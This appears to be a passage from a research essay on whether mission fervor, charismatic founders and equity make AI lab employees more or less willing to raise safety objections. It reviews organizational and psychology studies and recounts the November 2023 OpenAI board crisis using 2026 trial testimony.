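The main subject of the 2001 paper was what happens when a firm drops its founders' model. Of the 173 firms in the study, 101 supplied usable figures on staff turnover, which averaged about 13% a year. Turnover was higher the further a firm had moved from the original model.

The size of this effect needs careful interpretation because the researchers analyzed the square root of turnover. They reported that a firm that had changed on all three dimensions would lose about 4 percentage points more of its staff each year than one that hadn't changed, but they got this figure by squaring the difference between two square roots. Squaring each predicted value before subtracting gives a gap of about 14 points, with turnover of roughly 21% a year against 7%.

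A gap like that quickly changes who works at a company. By the researchers' calculation, a firm that loses 13% of a group each year has 57% of it left after four years, while a firm that loses 26% has just under 30% left.

Giving up a commitment or star model seemed to be especially disruptive. The estimates imply that if a firm would otherwise lose 9% of its staff a year, switching from either model to a mixture that fits no type would raise turnover to about 18%. The same switch from any other model would raise it to only about 11%. Baron and colleagues suggested that founders of commitment and star firms make stronger implicit promises to early employees, whom they often recruit personally. But only five firms made the switch from commitment or star, and the difference between 18% and 11% just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

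The extra departures seemed to be concentrated among the longest-serving staff, a pattern the researchers called "old guard disenchantment". They had also considered whether new hires might leave because they had joined for a reputation the firm no longer deserved. They warned that they didn't know when each firm had changed its model, so in some firms high turnover may have come first and prompted the change.

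Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that changing the employment model during a firm's first decade harmed its success and growth more than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider. Employees in these start-ups seem to have cared more about the terms they had joined on than about who was in charge. Probably few of the founders were charismatic in Weber's sense, so a lab whose staff are devoted to one person might behave differently.

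OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab that looked like a mixture of the star and commitment models, with elite researchers, a lot of autonomy and a strong shared purpose. It later became a company that sells products. The Stanford results imply that such a change would raise turnover, especially among early employees, even if the chief executive stayed the same.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, described something close to this eighteen months after the launch of ChatGPT. Hundreds of people had joined, many from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had mostly come from AI research or the safety community. Several senior people who worked on safety and policy had just left. An analyst Goldman interviewed thought some of the trouble was common to any company growing that fast. The recent fight over Altman's dismissal is another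 obvious cause. News coverage also favors the departures of famous researchers over those of salespeople who quit after three months.

Growth alone can also reduce early employees' influence. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote in a 2025 essay that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and more than 3,000 a year later. By then he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. If early employees are the ones most likely to object on the mission's behalf, hiring can make their objections easier to ignore, even if nobody fires or silences them.

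### How the labs bind their staff

Anthropic's culture interviews are a clear example of hiring for fit. Their effect on objections depends on which beliefs they select for. Recruits who fear AI look for danger, but those who also believe Anthropic must stay at the frontier already accept the usual reason for going ahead despite objections.

The journalist Karen Hao has given the most critical account of OpenAI's culture. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked at the company or were close to it. She told Big Think that OpenAI has a "quasi-religious sense of purpose" and that Altman often tells employees the company is unusual. She took that remark partly as a reference to how closely he wants them to agree. She thinks this has persuaded them that the ends justify the means.

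Hao has followed some employees for years and says their beliefs have shifted dramatically since they joined. She attributes this to echo chambers, where everyone they talk to each day is brilliant, respected and fervent, so they come to share the same beliefs. Kanter's renunciation and communion would produce roughly the same effect, but here no one has to forbid outside friendships.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the shift is that these employees were also watching AI systems become far more capable, often months before the public could. That would change many people's minds, whoever they socialized with. Hao regards much of the talk about superintelligence as mythology, so she has less reason to consider this explanation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing lab employees with equally well-informed researchers who work and socialize elsewhere.

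Long hours can narrow a person's life in a similar way. French-Owen's team built and launched Codex in seven weeks. He recalled working until eleven or midnight most nights, returning at seven in the morning, and working most weekends, with a newborn at home. He wrote about it with pride, and nobody seems to have forced him. Coser thought greedy institutions usually operate this way, without force. People on this schedule have little time for friends outside the company. A colleague who wants to delay the launch is also asking them to accept that some of their effort was wasted.

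The effect of company rituals is less obvious. The "Feel the AGI!" chants at OpenAI would count as communion in Kanter's terms, but that category is broad enough to include singing at a football match, and the chants didn't win Sutskever the staff's support against Altman. Shared ceremonies may make people fond of each other without determining whose side they take in a dispute.

Equity works more like Kanter's investment. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also put already earned shares at risk. A commune member who left without his farm was in a comparable position, although he hadn't been hoping to get rich from it.

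However, money tends to hold employees less firmly than it appears to. Baron and colleagues noted that star firms relied heavily on stock options and tended to lose people. Employees had no reason to stay for the options if the share price fell and made them worthless, and they could afford to cash in and leave if it rose. An AI researcher who has already sold enough shares to retire has little to fear from an argument with her manager. On this reasoning, equity should discourage objections most among people who are part of the way to a fortune.

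### Arguments inside OpenAI

Hao's own account includes a serious disagreement inside OpenAI. In 2019 the company announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it. Many outsiders thought this was a publicity stunt. Big Think quotes Hao as saying she eventually recognized the episode as the first clash between employees who feared AI would destroy humanity ("doomers") and those who expected it to bring enormous benefits ("boomers"). The doomers were leading the effort, and they wanted to advance quickly but release nothing until they knew how to make it safe.

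So for a few months a safety objection changed what the lab did, even though OpenAI was already the kind of place Hao calls quasi-religious. The worried people were in charge of the project, so this wasn't junior staff overruling their leaders. OpenAI released the full model later that year. By Hao's account, both sides had shifted a little by then, partly because an open-source version had appeared and done no great harm, and some of the boomers resented being criticized for a decision they disagreed with.

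Former employees also describe considerable freedom. French-Owen called OpenAI very bottom-up, especially in research, where people started projects without waiting for permission and good ideas could come from anyone. He also thought outsiders underestimated how much safety work went on there, most of it on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. But the freedom he described was the freedom to build things, and an engineer who can start a project may still have no way to stop one.

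Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, described something closer to open argument. When he left in October 2024 after six years, he wrote that some colleagues had told him they were sad to see him go because he had often been willing to raise concerns. He urged those who remained to speak their minds and warned that the company would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink. His long career there suggests that a senior person could object repeatedly and keep his job, but his colleagues' gratitude suggests that many of them had been relying on him to raise concerns.

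### Having no doubts, or hiding them

The field studies don't show that intense loyalty leads employees to keep their concerns to themselves. Kanter measured how long communities lasted, and the Stanford researchers measured turnover and business success. Kunda and Barker came closer by listening to how people talked at work, but neither counted the concerns that people withheld.

Low turnover reveals little about how much employees object. In Hirschman's terms, loyal employees might stay because they are arguing and expect to win, or because they have given up arguing and trust the leaders to sort things out. A survey of human resources departments would find the same turnover in both cases. High turnover is just as hard to interpret. Longtime employees who left a firm in the Stanford study may have objected for a year first, or they may have left without objecting at all.

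Commitment practices can also keep employees from forming an objection in the first place. An employee who was hired because she shared the lab's outlook, and has spent three years among people who share it, may look at an alarming test result and sincerely conclude that the risk is worth taking. If a researcher asked whether she felt free to speak up, she would truthfully say yes.

In the chain from hazard to decision, this is a failure to judge the hazard serious, so encouraging people to speak up would not fix it. Anonymous reporting channels and promises not to retaliate help people who have doubts but are afraid to express them. If most staff have no doubts, a lab would benefit more from hiring people who disagree with it, or from showing outsiders the same test results and comparing their reactions with the staff's.

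To tell the two problems apart, a researcher could ask new employees how risky they think the lab's plans are and what they have told their managers about those risks, then repeat both questions every six months. If the ratings stayed high while reports to managers nearly stopped, employees would be withholding their concerns. If the ratings fell much faster than those of outside experts who had seen the same evidence, the lab's culture would be changing what employees believe. The researcher would also have to keep surveying people who leave, since the average could otherwise fall just because the most worried employees had gone.

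## Do devotion to a mission and charismatic leaders make people speak up less?

Psychologists and management researchers have studied parts of this question through experiments and surveys with participants including students, restaurant staff and zookeepers, but no one from a frontier lab. The results suggest that devotion to a group doesn't by itself stop people from speaking up, and that how a leader treats disagreement matters more than how inspiring the leader is.

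### Groupthink

In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis proposed a theory, which he called groupthink, of how able people make disastrous decisions together. One of his main examples was the Kennedy administration's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so badly that they stop examining the plan. They assume the group is morally right, put pressure on anyone who disagrees, and keep their own doubts to themselves. Some act as "mindguards", protecting the leader from information that might upset the consensus. Janis thought groupthink was most likely when a group was cut off from outsiders, under stress, full of like-minded people, and led by someone who pushed his preferred answer.

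Frontier labs seem to fit Janis's description of groups prone to groupthink. Their staff share a mission, keep much of their work secret and often believe they are in a race. But Janis drew his theory from a few government decisions, most of which he chose because they had ended badly. According to The Psychologist, he apparently considered experiments and surveys sterile.

Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little support for Janis's central claim that cohesion leads to groupthink. In three of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, although in one of those three studies the cohesive groups also discouraged dissent more.

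The experimenters often had to create cohesion artificially, for example by telling strangers that their personalities were compatible. Some critics doubt that these strangers ever saw themselves as a group, so the results may not apply to employees who have spent years at a lab and whose friends all work there.

In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine experiments and found no overall link between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. They did find hints that cohesion harmed decisions in larger groups, and when it came from members liking each other rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group. If the same is true of AI labs, friendships among staff could be a bigger obstacle to good decisions than their shared mission.

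The experiments on leaders gave more consistent results. In a 1994 experiment, groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mindguarding, and mentioned fewer facts, than groups with nondirective leaders. In a 1985 experiment, groups tended to accept the solution that a directive leader announced early on, but their members were less likely to agree with it in private. Those members were silent in the strict sense, because they had doubts and withheld them.

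Some of the historical research also suggests that people hold back because of the leader. In a 1992 study of ten government decisions, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that faults in a group's structure and procedures were associated with groupthink, while cohesion was not. Bertram Raven argued that Nixon's advisers during Watergate were loyal to Nixon and wanted to belong to his circle, but weren't a close team. Paul 't Hart thought Reagan's advisers in the Iran–Contra affair had complied in advance with what they assumed he wanted. A founder's devoted staff could do the same even if the founder never discouraged objections.

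Historical cases can also help distinguish people who have no doubts from people who hide them. Clark McCauley reexamined six groupthink decisions and concluded that in four, the advisers had come to believe in the plan. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, he concluded that they went along in public without being convinced.

*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that after almost 40 years, researchers had adequately tested only a few of the groupthink model's 24 variables. The tests so far give more reason to worry about a founder who opens the meeting by stating his own view than about employees who believe in the mission.

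### Members who object because they care

In groupthink theory, attachment to the group is a danger to dissent, but the psychologist Dominic Packer has argued that it can also motivate dissent. People who identify strongly with a group, meaning that membership is an important part of how they see themselves, usually conform more than others do. But Packer's normative conflict model predicts that they will challenge one of the group's norms if they think it is harming the group. Members who care less have little reason to make that effort and are more likely to keep their distance.

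*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reported four studies that support the model. In the first, people recalled times they had disagreed with their group, and those who identified strongly with it said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, strongly identified members were willing to dissent when prompted to consider how a norm could harm their group, but not when prompted to consider how it could harm individuals. Packer had found a similar pattern in a 2009 paper, in which strongly identified members dissented about collective problems while weakly identified members stayed silent.

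If this applies to AI labs, whether devoted employees speak up depends heavily on what they think would harm the group. An unsafe launch mainly endangers people outside the lab. An employee who identifies with the mission of benefiting humanity would see that as a betrayal of the group's purpose and should want to object. Her equally devoted colleague, who identifies with the company, may instead think the harm would come from a three-month delay that lets a competitor get ahead. He would then see her objection as the threat. The model predicts opposite behavior from these two people, even though they would give the same answer if surveyed about how much the lab means to them.

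Most early tests of the model used informal groups or groups based on shared opinions, which rarely have power over their members' pay. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) extended it to working adults. It examined "constructive deviance", which means breaking an organization's rules to help it. Employees who identified more with their organization did more of this, but only when they were very uncomfortable about a conflict between its norms and their own standards. The study is only indirect evidence about voice, because an engineer who shows an alarming test result to another team without permission might never raise it with her manager.

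*Quitting before leaving* measured voice itself in a survey of 499 managers in the restaurant industry. Emotional attachment to the company did not directly predict how much these managers spoke up, but those who intended to leave spoke up less. This complicates Hirschman's idea that voice works best when members might leave. A boss may listen more carefully to someone who could leave, but that person may already have stopped trying to improve the company.

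Few people see a restaurant chain as a historic cause, so the result is weak evidence about fervor. Two opposite tendencies could also be cancelling out. If attached employees speak up more when they see the company harming itself, and less the rest of the time, a survey that averages over both situations may find no relationship.

How colleagues respond to an objection may depend on who makes it. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which groups judged members more favorably if they seemed loyal, typical of the group and likely to support it in future. A researcher who joined a lab in its first year and has often defended it in public might therefore get a better hearing than a new hire with the same evidence, though someone that committed may no longer see a reason to object.

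### Callings, and suspicions of hypocrisy

Safety researchers often describe their work as something they feel morally bound to do, and so do zookeepers. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers about what their work meant to them, then tested the resulting ideas with a survey of keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada.

Zookeepers with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in the job. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty, to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. Willingness to sacrifice could make a keeper less likely to complain about how her employer treats her, while higher standards could make her more likely to notice failings that a less committed colleague would dismiss, particularly if they affect the animals. Bunderson and Thompson did not measure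 how often the keepers took complaints of either kind to management.

The comparison with AI labs is weakest on money. A zookeeper on a low salary gives up income every month and may feel that this earns her the right to criticize. A lab employee whose shares are worth millions gives up much less, however strong her sense of calling.

High standards can also change how employees interpret a leader's decisions. *When Company Values Backfire* (Edmondson and Cha, 2002) describes a chief executive who had worked to promote strong values at his small advertising firm. When he decided to expand the business, his staff thought he was being greedy, though the researchers believed the staff had misread him. The researchers used this case to develop a theory of how well-meaning leaders come to look like hypocrites. In their view, employees use the company's values to interpret what the leader does,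 and the stronger the values are, the more decisions seem to violate them, which leaves employees disenchanted.

Staff at a frontier lab have many opportunities to reach that conclusion. If a founder has spent years warning about a reckless race, employees may see a new product, a funding round or a government contract as proof that he never meant it. They might be right, but a leader accused of hypocrisy is likely to prefer the explanation that his staff have misunderstood.

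It is unclear whether disenchantment leads to more objections. An employee who suspects hypocrisy has a new grievance but is also less confident that the leader would respond to it. Edmondson and Cha advised leaders to invite discussion and work hard to get honest feedback, which would be unnecessary if disappointed employees always came forward. They also studied only one firm, in depth, to develop a theory, so we can't infer from their study how common the reaction is.

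### Inspiring people and listening to them

Many management researchers study "transformational" leaders, who inspire people with a vision and encourage them to put shared goals ahead of their own interests. This style overlaps heavily with charisma. In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) compared it with a plainer quality, managerial openness, which means showing subordinates that you want to hear from them and take their ideas seriously.

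Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a restaurant chain about their general manager's behavior and their own willingness to speak up. Employees reported speaking up more under both transformational leaders and leaders who were open to their ideas. Detert and Burris also followed 223 shift managers at the chain over ten months. When they accounted for how much each shift manager had spoken up earlier, only a leader's openness was still linked to speaking up.

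The effects were small. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, leadership explained an extra 6% of the differences in how much employees spoke up in the first study and 2% in the second. Two percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. If managers' openness and how much employees speak up both follow a bell curve, about 54% of people whose manager is more open than the median would speak up more than the median employee, compared with 46% of people whose manager is less open.

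Detert and Burris suspected that the effect might be larger elsewhere. A cook who dislikes his manager can find similar work nearby, but an employee with skills that only one company needs has more reason to worry about the boss's reaction. AI researchers don't clearly fit either case. Competitors want to hire them, but they could lose unvested shares by leaving, and only a few companies do the same work.

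Psychological safety partly explained the link between openness and voice, which was stronger among shift managers whose bosses rated them as better performers. For those with poorer ratings, one of the paper's graphs shows predicted voice falling as transformational leadership rises. The paper doesn't discuss that part of the graph, so it is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that an inspiring leader encourages top performers to speak while intimidating everyone else. That would matter in a lab, where the junior employee who runs the tests may be the one who sees the problem.

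Employees may stay silent even when their immediate boss is supportive. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Trevino, 2010) drew on 89 interviews at a multinational technology company and found that leaders further up the hierarchy also shaped employees' beliefs about whether speaking up was safe or worthwhile. For example, an engineer who trusts her team leader could still say nothing because she has heard how the chief executive talks about critics.

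It also matters whether managers can act on objections. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, studied 136 restaurants at two points in time. The link between how much a restaurant's staff spoke up and how many left depended on whether its managers seemed able and willing to change things. A lab that collects objections and does nothing about them could lose the people who made them, which is worse for safety than never having asked.

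Managers may also feel threatened when employees speak up. In their 2014 paper *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel tested the idea that managers who doubt their competence avoid input to protect their egos. In a field study, such managers asked for input less often and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers made some participants doubt their ability as managers. Those participants were less interested in asking for input and harsher in judging an employee who spoke up.

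This evidence suggests that a very confident founder should be easier to approach than a nervous one. He may not mind being told he is wrong, because he is sure he is right. Employees would then raise concerns freely, but he would fail to act on them.

Researchers disagree about what usually happens to people who speak up. Burris and colleagues (2022) describe one line of work that found managers give these employees better performance ratings. Another expects managers to retaliate, for instance by doubting an employee's loyalty and giving her lower ratings. An accusation of disloyalty would be especially painful in a lab where loyalty to the company is supposed to be the same thing as loyalty to humanity.

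### Experiments on charisma

Jochen Menges, a leadership researcher, went to hear Barack Obama address 200,000 people in Berlin in 2008. He felt mesmerized but saw almost no emotion on the faces around him. *The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether charismatic leaders cause followers to hold their feelings in.

TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017) describes two studies. In one, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general, then watched a film clip of a couple reuniting or a couple losing a friend. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion on their faces. In the other, students imagined that they had worked for a particular kind of boss for six months and that senior management had either welcomed or rejected their big project. Students with a charismatic boss reported suppressing their feelings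 more, whether the news was good or bad. The researchers also found that leaders who paid attention to followers as individuals tended to bring out those followers' feelings.

The University of Cambridge, where Menges worked, presented this as evidence that charisma could have a hidden downside. Suppressing emotion takes mental effort, so awestruck followers might be less able to examine what the leader tells them. That is plausible, but the experiments measured emotion, not whether people spoke up, and keeping a straight face during a sad film is different from withholding a warning. The students had also only imagined or remembered their leaders.

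*The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion* (Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether charisma makes people less critical. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. One hundred participants watched a trained actor give a talk about climate change. Some saw a charismatic version full of rhetorical devices, gestures and facial expressions, and the others saw a neutral one. Both versions contained a few false statements.

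Participants caught about a third of the false statements whichever version they saw, with no statistically significant difference. But this is weak evidence that charisma had no effect, because a separate analysis found the data only about 1.5 times as likely if it had none as if it had one. Memory was slightly worse after the charismatic talk. Participants correctly sorted 62% of statements into those they had heard and those they hadn't, compared with 66% after the neutral talk. In a second experiment with 140 people, the charismatic version was no more persuasive and did not lead to larger donations.

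This is some reassurance that a gifted speaker doesn't automatically stop his audience from using their judgment. However, the task included only four false statements, and the speaker was an actor whom the participants had never met. The followers Weber described usually think they have seen proof of their leader's gift. Ten years of correct predictions about AI might make an employee far more deferential than any amount of gesturing would. Experimenters can't easily create that kind of belief in an afternoon. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The power and peril of charismatic leadership* also reports that Menges and his colleagues found a lack of systematic research on awe in organizations.

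### Why the studies disagree

The type of voice accounts for part of the disagreement. Researchers distinguish "promotive" voice, suggesting improvements, from "prohibitive" voice, warning that something is harmful. A 2017 meta-analysis by Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffery LePine examined the two separately. Safety dissent is nearly always prohibitive, but Detert and Burris studied suggestions for improvement. *We need more voices, not less! Promoting employee voice through transformational leadership* (2025) also covers only promotive voice, and relates it to employees' sense of their worth to the organization and their job security.

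Evidence that inspiring leaders encourage suggestions is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will tell them to stop. A founder could easily receive hundreds of ideas for making a model faster or more useful and hear almost nothing about whether to release it. He would probably conclude that his staff were outspoken, though they were outspoken mainly about improvements.

Most of these surveys relied on employees' own reports of how often they speak up. People who are proud of their company or their own courage may remember being franker than they were. Employees who admire their boss may rate both the boss and themselves highly, which would create a correlation even if the boss's behavior had no effect on theirs. In the first restaurant study, for example, the same employees rated the manager and themselves.

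Recordings avoid that problem, but they are rare. In 2021 Mark Noort and colleagues analyzed cockpit voice recordings from aviation accidents to see how crews spoke up about danger and how others listened. They concluded that speaking up to someone in authority was not enough. A survey that only asked crew members whether they had voiced a concern would have missed how others listened. An equivalent study at an AI lab would need recordings or written messages from meetings about a launch, and a record of what each person believed beforehand.

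Even accurate measurements would leave the direction of cause uncertain. An open manager may encourage people to talk, but a team that raises sensible concerns may also teach its manager that listening is worthwhile. Employees may come to identify with a lab because it once took their advice. Those it ignored may have left before the survey, so devotion and speaking up would appear together among the people who remained. Following the same employees over time, as Detert and Burris did for ten months, reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

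Researchers also mean different things by charisma. Engelbert and colleagues observe that many confuse it with transformational leadership or define it by its results. A study that calls a leader charismatic because his followers are enthusiastic can't then use their enthusiasm to show what charisma does. And a restaurant manager with a good vision statement is unlikely to affect people in the same way as someone they believe can foresee the future.

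### When fervor should silence people, and when it should provoke them

Fervor can affect both whether employees recognize a hazard and whether they speak up once they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of devoted employees who recognize a hazard raise it, compared with 30% of less devoted colleagues. The devoted employees would raise more warnings only if they recognized hazards more than half as often as their colleagues. A lab that hires people for their courage and then teaches them that every risk is worth taking could get fewer warnings than an ordinary company.

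Packer and Chasteen's evidence suggests that mission fervor should provoke dissent when employees think the lab is damaging its own mission. They are most likely to think so when the lab has set a clear standard, such as a published promise to run a certain test before release. If the lab skips the test, employees can show that something has gone wrong without arguing about the future of civilization. Fervor should discourage dissent when the lab has persuaded its staff that falling behind a competitor is the greatest danger to the mission, because each objection then seems to increase the risk they joined the lab to prevent.

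Devotion should also discourage some objections more than others. A devoted employee can say that the lab needs better security without giving up any of her beliefs, but to say that it should stop building larger models, she may have to accept that she has spent years making the world more dangerous. This is a second reason, besides Shils's, to expect more objections to how the lab does its work than to whether it should do the work at all.

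A charismatic leader probably silences people most when he announces his view early and they already believe his judgment is better than theirs. The groupthink experiments suggest he could reduce this effect by letting others speak first. He could also hold people accountable for the decision. In a 1991 experiment that Esser describes, participants who expected to account for their group's choice had more trouble agreeing and were less willing to take risks. A follow-up found similar results among men but not among women, so relying on accountability alone would be unwise.

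If the findings of Menges and colleagues apply outside laboratory studies, awe should matter less when employees have regular individual contact with the leader. A founder who talks to the whole company twice a month may seem remote to nearly everyone listening, even if he thinks he is approachable. If he invites objections but never acts on any, employees will probably learn that objecting changes nothing. Some may leave, and others may keep contributing ideas about everything except safety.

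These conditions can change much faster than people's devotion does. An employee may say nothing for three years because she trusts the founder to protect the mission, then object fiercely within a week of deciding that he has abandoned it. If so, dissent at a mission-driven lab should come in bursts after a broken promise or a shocking decision, separated by long quiet periods. Where staff mainly want a good job, objections should be more evenly spread and probably less intense. A manager who measured dissent during a quiet period could easily mistake employees' trust for agreement with everything the lab was doing.

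## What did the 2023 OpenAI board crisis show?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board of directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. Employees who object to a lab's conduct usually have to persuade somebody with more power, but here the objectors included a majority of the board, which had the legal power to remove him.

The best evidence about Altman's firing comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, jurors heard sworn accounts of the firing from most of the people involved. They took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150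 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that they didn't rule on the merits. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the jury's role was advisory, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. So no court has decided whether Altman misled his board. Most of the witnesses also had something at stake. The former directors were defending their decision, Altman was defending his reputation, and two of his former executives now run competing companies.

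### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the whole organization, including its for-profit business. When it announced Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI (2023) said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. Most directors were independent and owned no shares in the company.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that nonprofit directors owe their organization care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that they may fire a chief executive who isn't advancing it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 by then. This part of his opinion is fairly conventional, though.

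The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University.

McCauley was cautiously optimistic about this structure when she joined in 2018, but the structure worked only if management kept the board informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, recalled that the entire board had been extremely concerned about the launch. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she has four children with Musk, but she also considered Altman a friend.

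The directors and Altman disagreed about who should be on the board. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's deposition, in which she agreed that Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert and said he generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought D'Angelo clearly didn't meet the board's agreed definition of a conflict. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

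In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Local News Matters (2026). In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever recalled that the paper had praised Anthropic and said he had thought it close to inappropriate for a director to publish it. At least once, he supported asking Toner to leave. Within weeks he and Toner voted together to fire Altman, so the firing is hard to explain as the work of a settled safety faction.

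### The complaints that reached the directors

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, first took her complaints to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati wrote that constant panic was causing chaos and asked Altman to bring his concerns directly to her so she didn't hear them from others. She later testified that her criticisms were entirely about management.

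Murati also gave screenshots to Sutskever, who used them in a 52-page memo about Altman. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for unrelated reasons. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, at their request, in a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down.

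Sutskever was a co-founder, a director and one of the company's largest shareholders. He had strong convictions and could easily have found another job, but he stayed quiet until he thought someone with power might act, because he didn't expect anyone to do so before then. If he thought an open objection was pointless, a junior engineer could reasonably have thought the same.

Working in secret also weakened Sutskever's evidence. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He included a story about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run. Murati said she had heard the story from another executive, but Sutskever never asked that executive about it. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain employees, but he didn't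 know whether they had.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document dismissing Altman on November 16. They told him by video call the next day, removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples.

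WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, called the firing "amateur city" in court and said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor. McCauley testified that directors had received secondhand reports of Altman and Brockman giving employees another version, phoning them to say, "There's been an evil coup."

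OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and said so even more directly than that. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure the board wasn't facing them.

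Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled Toner as the director most supportive of it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board publicly defended its decision as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the firing. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

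Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee. Staff then signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 750 people signed, according to Field, or around 97% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. Published counts vary because people kept signing. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

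The directors gave in on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined. He described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced the main conclusions of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, overseen by two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had been entitled to fire him, though his conduct hadn't required it. It also found that they had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

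OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. Zilis told the jury she was most concerned that the public never learned what had really happened. McCauley had doubts about Taylor because she recalled him saying he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence, but said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

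### Safety complaints and complaints about candor

OpenAI also said in its summary of the review that the firing had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security. McCauley's deposition complicates this, because she agreed that each of six incidents listed by a lawyer had contributed to the decision. Several involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release.

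| Incident McCauley confirmed | Link to safety | Type of complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | Expertise in oversight | Resisting oversight |
| He said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Safety review | False statement |
| He didn't disclose that a GPT-4 test in India had skipped the review | Safety review | Missing information |
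| He didn't tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Indirect | Missing information |
| He said McCauley wanted Toner off the board | None | False statement |
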